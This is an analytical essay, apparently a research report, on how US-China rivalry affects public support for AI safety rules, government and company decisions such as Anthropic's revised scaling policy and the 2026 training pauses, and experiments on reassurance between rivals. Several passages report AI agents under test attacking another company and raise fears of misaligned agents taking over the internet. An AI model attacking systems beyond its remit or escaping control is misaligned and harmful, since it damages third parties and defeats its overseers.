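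Republicans disagree about Trump's handling of AI. In a poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos from October 9 to 13, 2026, 80% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved of it, compared with 49% of other Republicans, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Two-thirds of all respondents said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

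Trump has argued that data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies need, will help the United States defeat China in the AI race. Even so, 66% of Americans in that poll opposed building new ones in the country, and 58% of Republicans opposed one in their own community. His argument has clearly not won over most people, but opposition might have been even higher if nobody had mentioned China. Many people also object to data centres for local reasons, such as noise and electricity bills, so these answers are only indirect evidence about support for safety rules.

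All three polls from the autumn of 2026 found that Americans are uneasy about AI, even though AP-NORC and Ipsos recruit people at random while YouGov's respondents volunteer to take surveys. But the polls took place when, as the Los Angeles Times noted, even leaders of companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown. Support for caution might decline in a year with less alarm about AI, or after a Chinese breakthrough.

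### Do Americans expect Beijing to keep an agreement?

In the Gingrich project's poll, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Overall, 4% trusted it a great deal, compared with 16% of Generation Z.

Many of the people who distrusted China wanted limits on American AI anyway. Since 74% did not trust China to comply and 66% initially wanted limits, at least 40% must have given both answers. Even after the pollsters raised the Chinese threat, the overlap was at least 24% of respondents.

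These people would be making a mistake in a stag hunt, but they may not see AI as one. If they think a badly tested American system would harm Americans whatever China did, testing it makes sense even if China cheats. For example, an American who worries mainly about chatbots harming children has no reason to worry less because Chinese companies are careless.

Distrust is also a vague measure of what people expect. Someone who thinks China has a 45% chance of complying could reasonably say they don't trust it to. The average answers to GovAI's 2018 questions about cooperation with China were below 50% but well above zero.

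The wording of poll questions matters here as well. Even a supporter of arms control might say no if asked, "Do you trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement?" The same person could, without contradiction, support an agreement that let inspectors from each country visit the other's data centres, and pollsters could ask about that instead. The Gingrich project asked about trust, not about whether talks were worthwhile.

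### Safety and innovation in seven countries

American polls can't show whether people elsewhere make the same choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. In their conjoint experiment, respondents compared invented proposals whose features varied at random, so that researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

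Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

- The aim was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation.
- Either governments or technology companies would write the rules.
- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

Respondents chose one proposal from each pair. Across the seven countries, they chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, about 56% of the time versus 44%. This gap understates their preference for safety, because in roughly 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. Where the aims differed, respondents must have chosen safety about 60% of the time. The proposals' other two features affected choices about a quarter as much as the aim did.

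The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China it was small enough that it could be due to chance, since a difference at least that large would appear about 7% of the time if Chinese respondents had no preference. But when Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation, agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

Before the experiment, respondents also rated AI on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Those who saw more risk preferred safety over innovation more strongly, as did those who found AI's consequences hard to predict. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the comparison can't show that fear of AI causes the preference. Cautious people may both see more risk in AI and prefer safer policies in other areas, such as cars and food.

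Fear of AI and fear of a rival may have opposite effects on support for safety rules. News that a Chinese company had lost control of a powerful model could make Americans more afraid of AI, which would increase support, and more afraid of China, which might reduce it. A poll that asked only about "concern" over Chinese AI would not distinguish the two fears.

In an exploratory comparison, highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than others. Most of them have no influence on AI policy, but officials tend to come from this group. If officials share its preferences, they may be more willing than the average voter to accept risk for the sake of innovation, even when they aren't thinking about China.

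None of the invented proposals mentioned a rival country, so the experiment measures the effect of a proposal's aim, not of fear. Researchers could address this by also varying whether China has adopted the same rule. If Americans chose a proposal 56% of the time when China had adopted the rule and 44% when it had refused, the 12-point difference would show how much their support depended on China's behaviour. Chinese respondents could judge the same proposals with the United States as the rival.

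### National or international rules?

Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. In the two leading AI powers, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that citizens of the two leading powers think about their country's competitive position, as people do in debates about trade. Common rules would constrain these two powers more than countries with less AI to regulate. Distrust of the rival could produce the same answers. An American respondent might imagine Chinese officials weakening the rules, and a Chinese respondent might imagine Washington using them to hold China back.

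Chinese respondents may also trust their own government more than foreign ones. They preferred rules written by governments to rules written by companies, but so did Germans and Britons, who still wanted international rules. So a general preference for government is not enough to explain the Chinese answers. Fear of giving a politically risky answer is not enough either, since Beijing officially supports both global cooperation on AI and each country's right to make its own rules.

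Fear of foreign weapons does not seem to weaken support for international rules in general. Across the seven countries, people preferred such rules more strongly for AI in warfare than for AI in policing or the workplace. But that average includes five countries that are not leading the race, and Brazilians, for example, can welcome limits on American and Chinese weapons without giving up any of their own country's.

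## Have governments and companies put off safety measures because of a rival?

Politicians and executives often mention China when they explain why they won't slow AI down, but the mention alone is weak evidence that China is their real reason. Suppose half of the people who oppose a safety rule do so out of fear of China, and the other half just dislike regulation. If 90% of the first group and 80% of the second mention China in public, fear of China is the real reason for only about 53% of the opponents who mention it.

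A decision should pass three tests before anyone blames it on rivalry. Somebody involved must have cited the rival in public. There must be evidence that this argument changed the decision, such as a shifted vote or a draft that officials rewrote. And there must be a plausible account of what would have happened without the rival. Below, the evidence counts as weak if a case passes only the first test, moderate if it passes two, and strong if it passes all three.

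### The AI Action Plan

The title of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", presents AI as a race. In the plan, the administration told federal agencies to remove rules that hold AI back and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding.

It is harder to show that fear of China changed the policy, because Trump would probably have deregulated AI even if China had been far behind. He had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal that order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas".

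The administration also relaxed some restrictions on selling chips to China that summer. Security experts and officials from Trump's first term protested in a letter to the commerce secretary (Phenomenal World, 2025). A government that mainly feared being overtaken by China would have had reason to tighten the restrictions instead. However, the sales don't prove that officials weren't worried about China, because some may have thought that selling chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

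In the plan, the administration also called for safety research on how to understand and control AI systems, and for government tests of the most advanced models for national security risks. The evidence that rivalry led it to drop or delay safety measures here is weak.

### State laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Some opponents warned that it would help China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his stated reasons were that it covered only the largest models, might give the public a false sense of security, and could hold back innovation. The argument about China may have influenced him, but he also had California's AI companies to think about, so the veto, too, is weak evidence that governments have put off safety measures because of a rival.

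The argument then failed in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz said that conflicting state rules would help China win. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opposition was weaker than that count suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had clearly lost. The ban would also have blocked many state laws, such as those on AI in hiring, that have little effect on who builds the most powerful model. Many of its supporters presumably wanted less regulation for reasons unrelated to China.

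Newsom signed a different safety law, SB 53, that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. Anthropic (2026) lists both among the laws that have started to require developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure and is weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed. Warnings about China may have helped weaken it, but companies would have lobbied for a weaker law anyway.

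### Trump's refusal to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. Trump refused, arguing that the United States had to keep its lead over China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter" (The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*).

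This is a better example than the Action Plan because Trump cited China as his reason for rejecting a specific request. If he really thinks the winner takes everything, he sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and evidence that China would be careful wouldn't persuade him to slow down.

But The New Indian Express also reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Someone who thinks the danger is invented has no reason to slow down, whether or not China is competing.

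In November Trump gave another reason, telling Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). By then he no longer dismissed the danger entirely. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report on the meeting, reports that he described the technology as almost entirely positive but with some negative aspects that call for great care.

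The September refusal therefore passes the first test and perhaps the second. It fails the third, because Trump's other reasons would have led to the same refusal.

### Who are Anthropic's competitors?

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it uses to manage catastrophic risks. It had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to pause if it couldn't. Now it would delay only in certain situations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets these out in an appendix on competitors. In simplified form, they are:

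| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
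| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close and careless, or Anthropic can't tell how careful it is | No promise to delay |

The last row is what remains after the other three. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into a single year.

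The competitors in the appendix are AI developers. Anthropic names no country there, but a Chinese laboratory could be one of the competitors. The policy resembles the stag hunt because the second promise requires evidence about *all* competitors. A single careless laboratory with a highly capable model, whether in Hangzhou or California, would release Anthropic from that promise.

If the rival is another company, the case passes the first two tests. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which a developer that pauses alone lets those with the weakest protections set the pace. That explanation also suits a company that would lose customers by pausing, and Anthropic admits that the situation had not yet arisen. Earlier versions of the policy had allowed for changes if other developers didn't make similar commitments, so the break was smaller than it looked.

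The third test is harder because Anthropic gives other reasons for the change in its announcement. The company's safety tests often couldn't show whether a model had become dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards. The strictest standard for protecting a model from theft was, according to RAND, "currently not possible". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that the old rules gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would lead to a costly measure or a pause.

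Anthropic would probably have had to rewrite parts of the policy even if it had been the only AI developer. But a company with no competitors could have waited for better tests and security. The evidence that competition between developers weakened this promise is therefore moderate, perhaps strong.

There is only weak evidence that a hostile image of China led Anthropic to loosen its safety policy. China may have mattered indirectly, because Anthropic partly blames the change on an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which governments put competitiveness first, and American politicians often defend that priority by pointing to China. In another part of the policy, fear of foreign governments leads to more precautions. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable models protect them against even the best-equipped states, unless those states have joined a credible safety regime.

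### Companies that stopped anyway

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its post "Path to Astra". Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI paused more of the work on its most capable models after another incident in September, the Associated Press reported.

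These pauses were all short compared with the American lead. If Chinese laboratories were eight months behind, as the US Commerce Department estimated for DeepSeek, a two-week pause would use up about 6% of that lead. The Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot kept working, according to ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*.

The pauses show that companies will sometimes stop even when a rival doesn't. These companies had their own reasons to stop, because an AI system that attacks other companies can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. A danger that appears only years later, or that mostly affects other people, might not lead them to pause. We also can't tell whether the companies would have paused for longer without competitors.

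Many of their employees wanted more. Those who signed that summer's open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, still supported slowing down despite the rivalry, but by asking for an international effort they acknowledged that one country would find it hard to slow down alone.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a reply to the letter, suggests that the United States could start alone, partly because this would slow China too. Chinese companies learn from American models, so they would learn less from less capable ones.

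Suppose American AI improves by 10 points a year, and Chinese AI improves by 4 points plus half the American gain, for a total of 9. If the Americans slow to 6 points, the Chinese gain falls to 7, so China closes the gap by 1 point a year rather than the 3 it would if its own pace held at 9. Nobody knows how much Chinese progress depends on American models, but officials who ignore this dependence will overestimate how much of its lead the United States would lose by being careful.

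### Amodei's slowdown and its limits

In January 2026, Amodei thought an agreement to slow down would be very hard to reach, but by September he was calling for a slowdown. He had become more afraid of AI, and he did not describe China as more trustworthy. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that such a group could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

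He also says he did not support a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling more advanced ones, so extra time would have been of little use. This reason has nothing to do with China, so opposition to a pause is not always evidence that someone is afraid of a rival.

His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the pace of development, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

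Fear of China limits the second step. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, any slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. Amodei therefore still wants tighter chip restrictions and measures to stop Chinese companies from stealing models or training their own on the answers of American ones. According to The New Indian Express, his third step proposes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

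Amodei (2026) was more explicit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November. He proposed a law that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, but called a pause infeasible and undesirable because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His other reasons were AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. The head of a company thus cited rival states, not just rival companies, as a reason to reject a safety measure. But his other two reasons might have led him to reject it anyway, so the case doesn't pass the third test.

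Critics disagree about whether Amodei's fear of China is justified. Bauschard (2026) writes in *The Race to What?* that Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. But he agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

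*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making AI very safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would allow. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research soon, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States end the pause and proceed as slowly as it could without losing.

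Amodei's proposal could also make Chinese officials more suspicious, because it combines a request for cooperation with measures to hold their country back. The Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The newspaper follows the party line, so its view may not be what Chinese scientists think of the safety measures themselves.

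### Would they have hurried without China?

Competition for customers would continue even if China stopped developing AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames the pace of development on a few lightly regulated companies competing for market share and investors' money. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei also warned that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom".

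If China were the main obstacle, we would expect companies to welcome strict safety rules that applied equally to every American developer and caused little delay, because such rules would do little to help Beijing. If profit were the main obstacle, companies would oppose costly rules even when the rules didn't affect the lead over China. Karpf's explanation also fits Anthropic's policy revision better than fear of China does, since the competitors it refers to are developers. But his explanation doesn't account as well for why Amodei wanted American companies to agree on limits while restricting sales to Chinese ones.

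Doubt about whether inspections are technically possible can also delay safety measures. The New Indian Express argues that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre where AI is improving itself looks the same from outside as one where AI is answering questions about recipes. A better way to inspect data centres might solve that problem, but a friendlier image of China wouldn't.

### China's rules and Europe's delay

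A rival's lead doesn't always discourage regulation. After ChatGPT appeared, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and put a final version into force that August, though it softened the rules in between. The draft had required companies to ensure that their training data was true and accurate, while the final version asked them to take effective steps to improve it. The final version also exempted systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

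Officials may have loosened the rules to help Chinese companies catch up with American ones, but they also had a weak economy to worry about, and no company could have guaranteed that all its data was true. The evidence that they loosened the rules because of the American lead is therefore weak.

China has continued to regulate AI. In July 2026 new rules for humanlike chatbots took effect, and ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable some of their products, according to the South China Morning Post. But many Chinese rules are about censorship and consumer protection, so they are better evidence that Beijing will burden its companies than that it would slow its most advanced research.

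The European Union is the clearest example of a delay. In July 2026 it postponed the main duties for high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to The National Law Review. It postponed the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2028. Supporters said the delay would make European companies more competitive and give them time to prepare, because the technical standards they needed weren't ready.

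Europeans worried about falling behind the United States as well as China, so the delay doesn't depend on an enemy image. Economic rivalry meets the first two tests here, although the missing standards might have caused some delay anyway. A review limited to evidence of hostility towards China would miss this case.

### When fear leads to more restrictions

American export controls pass all three tests, but here fear of a rival led to more restrictions. The United States limited sales of chip-making equipment to China as early as 2019, added AI chips in 2022 and tightened those controls in each of the next three years, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. Officials said they wanted to keep the technology from China's armed forces. The controls reduced American companies' sales, so profit can't easily explain them, and without a rival there would have been little reason to impose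 them.

Beliefs about the race also shaped the controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a widespread view among American policymakers that the first country to build something like AGI wins. It identifies one of the controls' main sources as "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the chips it needs.

Anthropic has promoted this policy with a threatening image of the Chinese Communist Party. Speaking for the company, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most important controllable factor that could let the party close the gap. He added that Anthropic had stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based. In a later paper that looks ahead to the AI race in 2028, Anthropic wrote that the main task for America and its allies was not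 to squander their advantage.

Export controls make AI safer only if Americans use the time they gain for testing, or if keeping chips out of China prevents harm directly. Smugglers have supplied China with advanced chips, according to CNAS, and the controls can backfire because they give Chinese companies more reason to develop their own. AsiaOne reported that in November 2026 Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it could buy with a licence, while it tried to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If they catch up, Washington will lose much of its ability to slow Chinese AI.

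### Cooperation without trust

While Washington tightened these controls in November 2026, it was also setting up the AI dialogue with Beijing that the two governments had announced in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* shows that they had promised a further exchange of views, by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the two sides had yet to settle the details of the promised channel for reporting AI incidents, Veja reported.

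The next day Bessent announced their agreement on military AI. It went further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but its scope is unclear. In the interview AsiaOne reported, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. Later he said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The second version might let an AI system choose targets once a person has started the operation. Neither version requires a company to delay a model.

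American officials agreed to all this without viewing China much more warmly. In his speech on November 10, Bessent said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Ten days later he called some Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said keeping the American lead was the best defence against cyberattacks that use them.

Relations between the two presidents were much warmer. In Shenzhen, Trump called Xi "my friend" and told him that they would never have a problem as long as both were in charge, according to The Straits Times. That friendship may have mattered more than officials' opinions, because a president can set up a hotline without persuading Congress that China is trustworthy. The governments were also trying to preserve a trade truce, so they had reason to look for agreements that required little of either side.

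Fear of AI itself may also have brought the governments together. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argued that recent incidents with rogue AI made talks urgent despite the lack of trust. The incidents gave both governments a practical reason to talk, but they do not prove that fear was the cause.

An alert channel can be useful even between enemies. If an American company's AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese bank, the US government would want to explain before China retaliated. Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a government that had ordered the attack could say the same thing.

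## Does new information or seeing the other side's view reduce hostility?

More communication with a rival won't necessarily make people less hostile to it. Political scientists have tested whether people become less hostile when they imagine the rival's point of view, receive a reassuring gesture from it, hear facts that ought to calm them, or judge the rival in a group instead of alone.

The experiments cover weapons, treaties, foreign aid and games played for money. They can show how people judge a rival in general, but AI may differ from all of these.

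### Imagining the rival's point of view

Jervis blamed the security dilemma partly on failures of empathy. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek used parallel survey experiments in China and the United States to test whether imagining the other country's view would help. They found signs of the thinking behind the dilemma in both countries. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but it often led them to favour escalation over cooperation.

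Imagining the other side's view can make an official more likely to rush even when it increases his sympathy as intended. Suppose an American official puts the chance that China will develop AI carefully at 55%. In the stag hunt, where care is the better choice if that chance is above one half, he chooses care. Then he imagines being a Chinese official who believes that Washington wants to keep China poor. He feels more sympathy for Beijing, but he also concludes that a government in that position would hurry. He therefore lowers his estimate to 45% and chooses to rush.

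People may also imagine the rival's views inaccurately. If an American already thinks Chinese leaders want to dominate the world, he will imagine wanting the same when asked to think like one of them. The exercise gives him no new facts, so it may only make his existing image more vivid. Some people also find it unpleasant to see their own country through a foreigner's eyes. According to Quek's abstract in the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* listing, perspective taking can backfire when people perceive a threat to their identity or goals.

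Kertzer reports that security-dilemma thinking was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents. Quek's version of the abstract describes the pattern in both countries without saying it was stronger in either, so the difference is a weaker finding than the pattern itself. If the difference is real, it fits Abbe's view that Chinese observers hold the more negative image. It fits less well with the director task, in which Chinese students did much better than Americans. But that task tests whether people remember that someone else can't see a block on a grid, which may be a different skill from recognising that their own navy looks frightening to others.

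### Empathy and treaties

An experiment on treaties had a milder result. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves asked nearly 5,000 Americans whether the United States should ratify an invented but realistic agreement on climate change or nuclear weapons. Some first considered the agreement from the point of view of the leader of China or India.

On average, this made little difference to support for the treaty. The effect was largest among independents and moderate Republicans, as Casler and Groves had predicted. They reasoned that strong partisans are hard to persuade and that Democrats already tend to support international agreements. Because they predicted the pattern, it is less likely to be a chance result among many possible subgroups.

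Respondents who rated themselves as more empathetic were also more likely to support American participation in treaties. This doesn't mean that training people in empathy would increase support, because empathetic people may also differ from others in upbringing or politics. The experiment suggests that briefly asking people to take another's view has a much smaller effect than the correlation would imply.

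The exercise seems to have worked mainly by making people feel warmer towards the other country, and less by changing what they expected it to do. This may be why it did not backfire on average. Respondents who think about China's reasons for signing a climate treaty, which offers both countries something, will probably find some they share, but thinking about its reasons for building warships may make them afraid.

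AI could resemble either case. Most Americans share a Chinese official's wish to keep AI from escaping human control, but not his wish to overtake American laboratories. An American negotiator who practises seeing things from the official's perspective may therefore feel friendlier after a meeting about accidents but more worried after one about chips.

More time to think may also reduce hostility. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer report four studies: an experiment with time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of texts by American officials during the Cold War, and a case study of Ronald Reagan. They found that quick, intuitive judgement favours retaliation and firmness, while careful thought leads people towards diplomacy. Only the first study assigned people to think quickly, so the pattern in the other three may simply mean that diplomatic people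 like to deliberate. Firmness is sometimes the right response, but an official who has to respond to an AI incident within an hour may well choose a harsher one than he would after a week.

### How big should a first concession be?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed in a mathematical model that two peaceful governments can overcome any amount of distrust if they start with a concession of the right size. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, at Purdue University.

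The experiment worked as follows:

1. A computer paired players at random and secretly made each one "benign" or "hostile". Players knew their own type, and the chance that their partner was benign: one third, one half or two thirds.
2. Both chose at the same time whether to cooperate. The payoffs in this first round were between 0.2 and 2 times as large as in the second.
3. Each player saw what the other had done, guessed the other's type, and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.
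4. Both chose again, for the full second-round payoffs.

In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both players cooperated, 67 cents for refusing while the partner cooperated, 33 cents if both refused, and nothing for cooperating alone. These are the payoffs of the stag hunt between two careful countries, with each point worth 33 cents. For hostile players the first two payoffs were swapped, so they earned the most by refusing while the partner cooperated.

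The first round lets benign players identify each other only if hostile players don't cooperate to appear benign. Suppose each player has a one-third chance of being benign, and first-round payoffs are α times as large as second-round ones. A hostile player who cooperates in the first round gives up α × 33 cents, whatever his partner does. If this fools a benign partner, he gains 67 cents in the second round. Since only a third of partners are benign, his average gain is about 22 cents, so he won't cooperate if α is above two thirds. By a similar calculation, a benign player will risk cooperating if α is below 2. Between those limits, only benign players cooperate in the first round, so each can be sure that a partner who cooperates is benign.

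For any level of trust *t* below one half, these payoffs give a range of

2*t* < α < 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

Some size of first step always works, which is why Kydd thought peaceful states could reassure each other however little they trusted each other at first. But the range of sizes that work gets very narrow when trust is low. If *t* is 10%, the first step has to be worth between 20% and 25% of the final one. Two governments can't measure the value of a joint AI test or a delayed model that precisely, so the theory is less hopeful for bitter rivals than it sounds.

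### What the players did

The players behaved roughly as the model predicts, though they cooperated much less than it predicts. Larger gestures were better evidence of good intentions. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in the first round were benign, compared with nearly 85% at the highest stakes. But benign players were less willing to make the larger gestures, so pairs of them did best at medium stakes.

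Yoder and Haynes tested 18 combinations of trust and stakes. In 14 of them, the model predicts that two benign players will always cooperate in the second round. But with all levels of trust combined, benign pairs cooperated just over 40% of the time at the stakes where they cooperated most. Even when players knew that two thirds of the others were benign, the rate never rose above 54%. When only a third were benign, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time at medium stakes.

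Some of this caution was reasonable, because cooperation pays less if other people are also too cautious to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes accounted for this by calculating expected earnings from how often people actually cooperated. Benign players still refused to cooperate in the first round in 43% of the cases where cooperating would have earned them more. In one such case, cooperating earned an average of 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for refusing.

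The players who refused to cooperate also judged their partners less accurately. In conditions where benign players should have cooperated, those who cooperated guessed their partner's type correctly 79% of the time, and those who refused did so 65% of the time. Dislike of risk could explain the refusals but not the worse guesses, since a correct guess paid everyone the same. Yoder and Haynes conclude that a substantial share of people assume the worst. Inattentive players might also refuse and guess badly, but boredom or confusion would probably have changed how people played during the sessions, and their behaviour did not change much.

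American and Chinese officials have a harder task than these students did. Nobody tells them the odds that the other government is benign, and they disagree about what a concession is worth. But officials can talk, inspect and take many small steps, while the students had one chance with each partner and couldn't speak. Yoder and Haynes also think that experienced policymakers may act more rationally than undergraduates, though they don't rely on this assumption.

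### Deeds and words

Chinese leaders often say they don't want to replace the United States. Powers and Strange (2023), in *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, tested whether such statements reassure Americans and whether good conduct reassures them more. In 2021 they surveyed 813 people who worked at American foreign policy think tanks and advocacy groups, and 551 volunteers from the public.

All respondents read about an unnamed country that was growing quickly, was not a democracy and would be much more powerful in 25 years. It had a large foreign aid programme. In one version, the country followed international good practice, such as working with other donors, hiring local people and publishing its spending. In the other, it broke these norms and its aid mainly helped rich and well-connected people. Separately, its leaders were either satisfied with their influence in international economic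 institutions or demanded more.

The table shows roughly how much good conduct and satisfied words changed each answer, in percentage points.

| Answer | Good conduct, experts | Good conduct, public | Satisfied words, experts | Satisfied words, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country threatens US national security | −27 | −17 | −7 | −9 |
| It will change international rules in ways that hurt the US | −27 | −19 | −15 | −18 |
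| It should have more influence in economic institutions | +24 | +15 | +2 | +1 |

What a country's leaders said made it seem less threatening only if the country also behaved well. If its aid followed the rules and its leaders expressed satisfaction, the share of experts who saw a threat fell by another 15 percentage points, as did the share of the public. About 56% of experts saw a threat from a country that broke the rules, whatever its leaders said.

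The last row of the table shows that people can change their beliefs about a country without changing the policies they support. When a country said it was satisfied, people became less suspicious of it but no more willing to give it influence. Powers and Strange suggest that respondents saw no need to give a contented country more influence and thought it unwise to give more to a discontented one. Similarly, an American could come to believe that Beijing has modest aims in AI and still oppose selling it chips.

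The experiment may overstate how easily a real country could reassure people. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues found that it makes little difference whether a scenario is hypothetical, but that adding detail weakens the effects of experimental treatments. The real case of China involves a great deal of detail. Good conduct in foreign aid also demands fairly little of a government, so an ambitious one could use it to hide its plans until it was stronger, and the experts should perhaps have been less reassured by it.

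### Signals from China

For *The Elusive Consensus* (2026), Lin and Ralston surveyed 1,931 members of the public and 1,270 American foreign policy experts in December 2022 about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and power lines abroad. Of the experts, 255 had worked on national security, trade or development under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump.

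Everyone read that Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, had said concerns about the programme were overstated. One group read nothing else. A second also read that China was cancelling or restructuring African debts, which costs it money. A third also read that Africa and the United States could both gain from the programme, and a fourth that China was only doing what American investors do and deserved equal treatment.

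Lin and Ralston found only weak evidence that Americans agree on how threatening China is or how to interpret these signals. A Chinese offer on AI will therefore probably reassure some people in Washington and leave others unmoved, and its effect will depend on who is making the decisions. Every group read Wang's reassurance, so the experiment can't show what effect his basic message had. Respondents also learned of the debt relief from a Chinese official, which gave sceptics a reason to doubt it was happening.

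A government may overestimate how much its signals impress others. Quek ran three experiments on sunk costs, in which one player spends money to show determination. According to the University of Hong Kong, determined players were more likely to spend, as the theory predicts, but the players they were trying to impress did not give way as expected. Signals of peaceful intentions might work better than these signals of determination. But if they are also less convincing than the sender expects, American officials could give up something valuable, see no change in Beijing, and take this as proof of hostility when Chinese officials had only failed to see how much the Americans had given up.

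The type of cost a government bears to send a signal also matters, and in later work Quek distinguished four types. The AI examples in the table are invented.

| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once, whatever happens later | Dismantling a working data centre |
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its word | A president publicly promises to delay a model until it passes a test |
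| Instalment | Bit by bit in the future | Hosting foreign inspectors every year |
| Reducible | At once, but it can earn the cost back later | Making models easier to inspect, which may also attract cautious customers |

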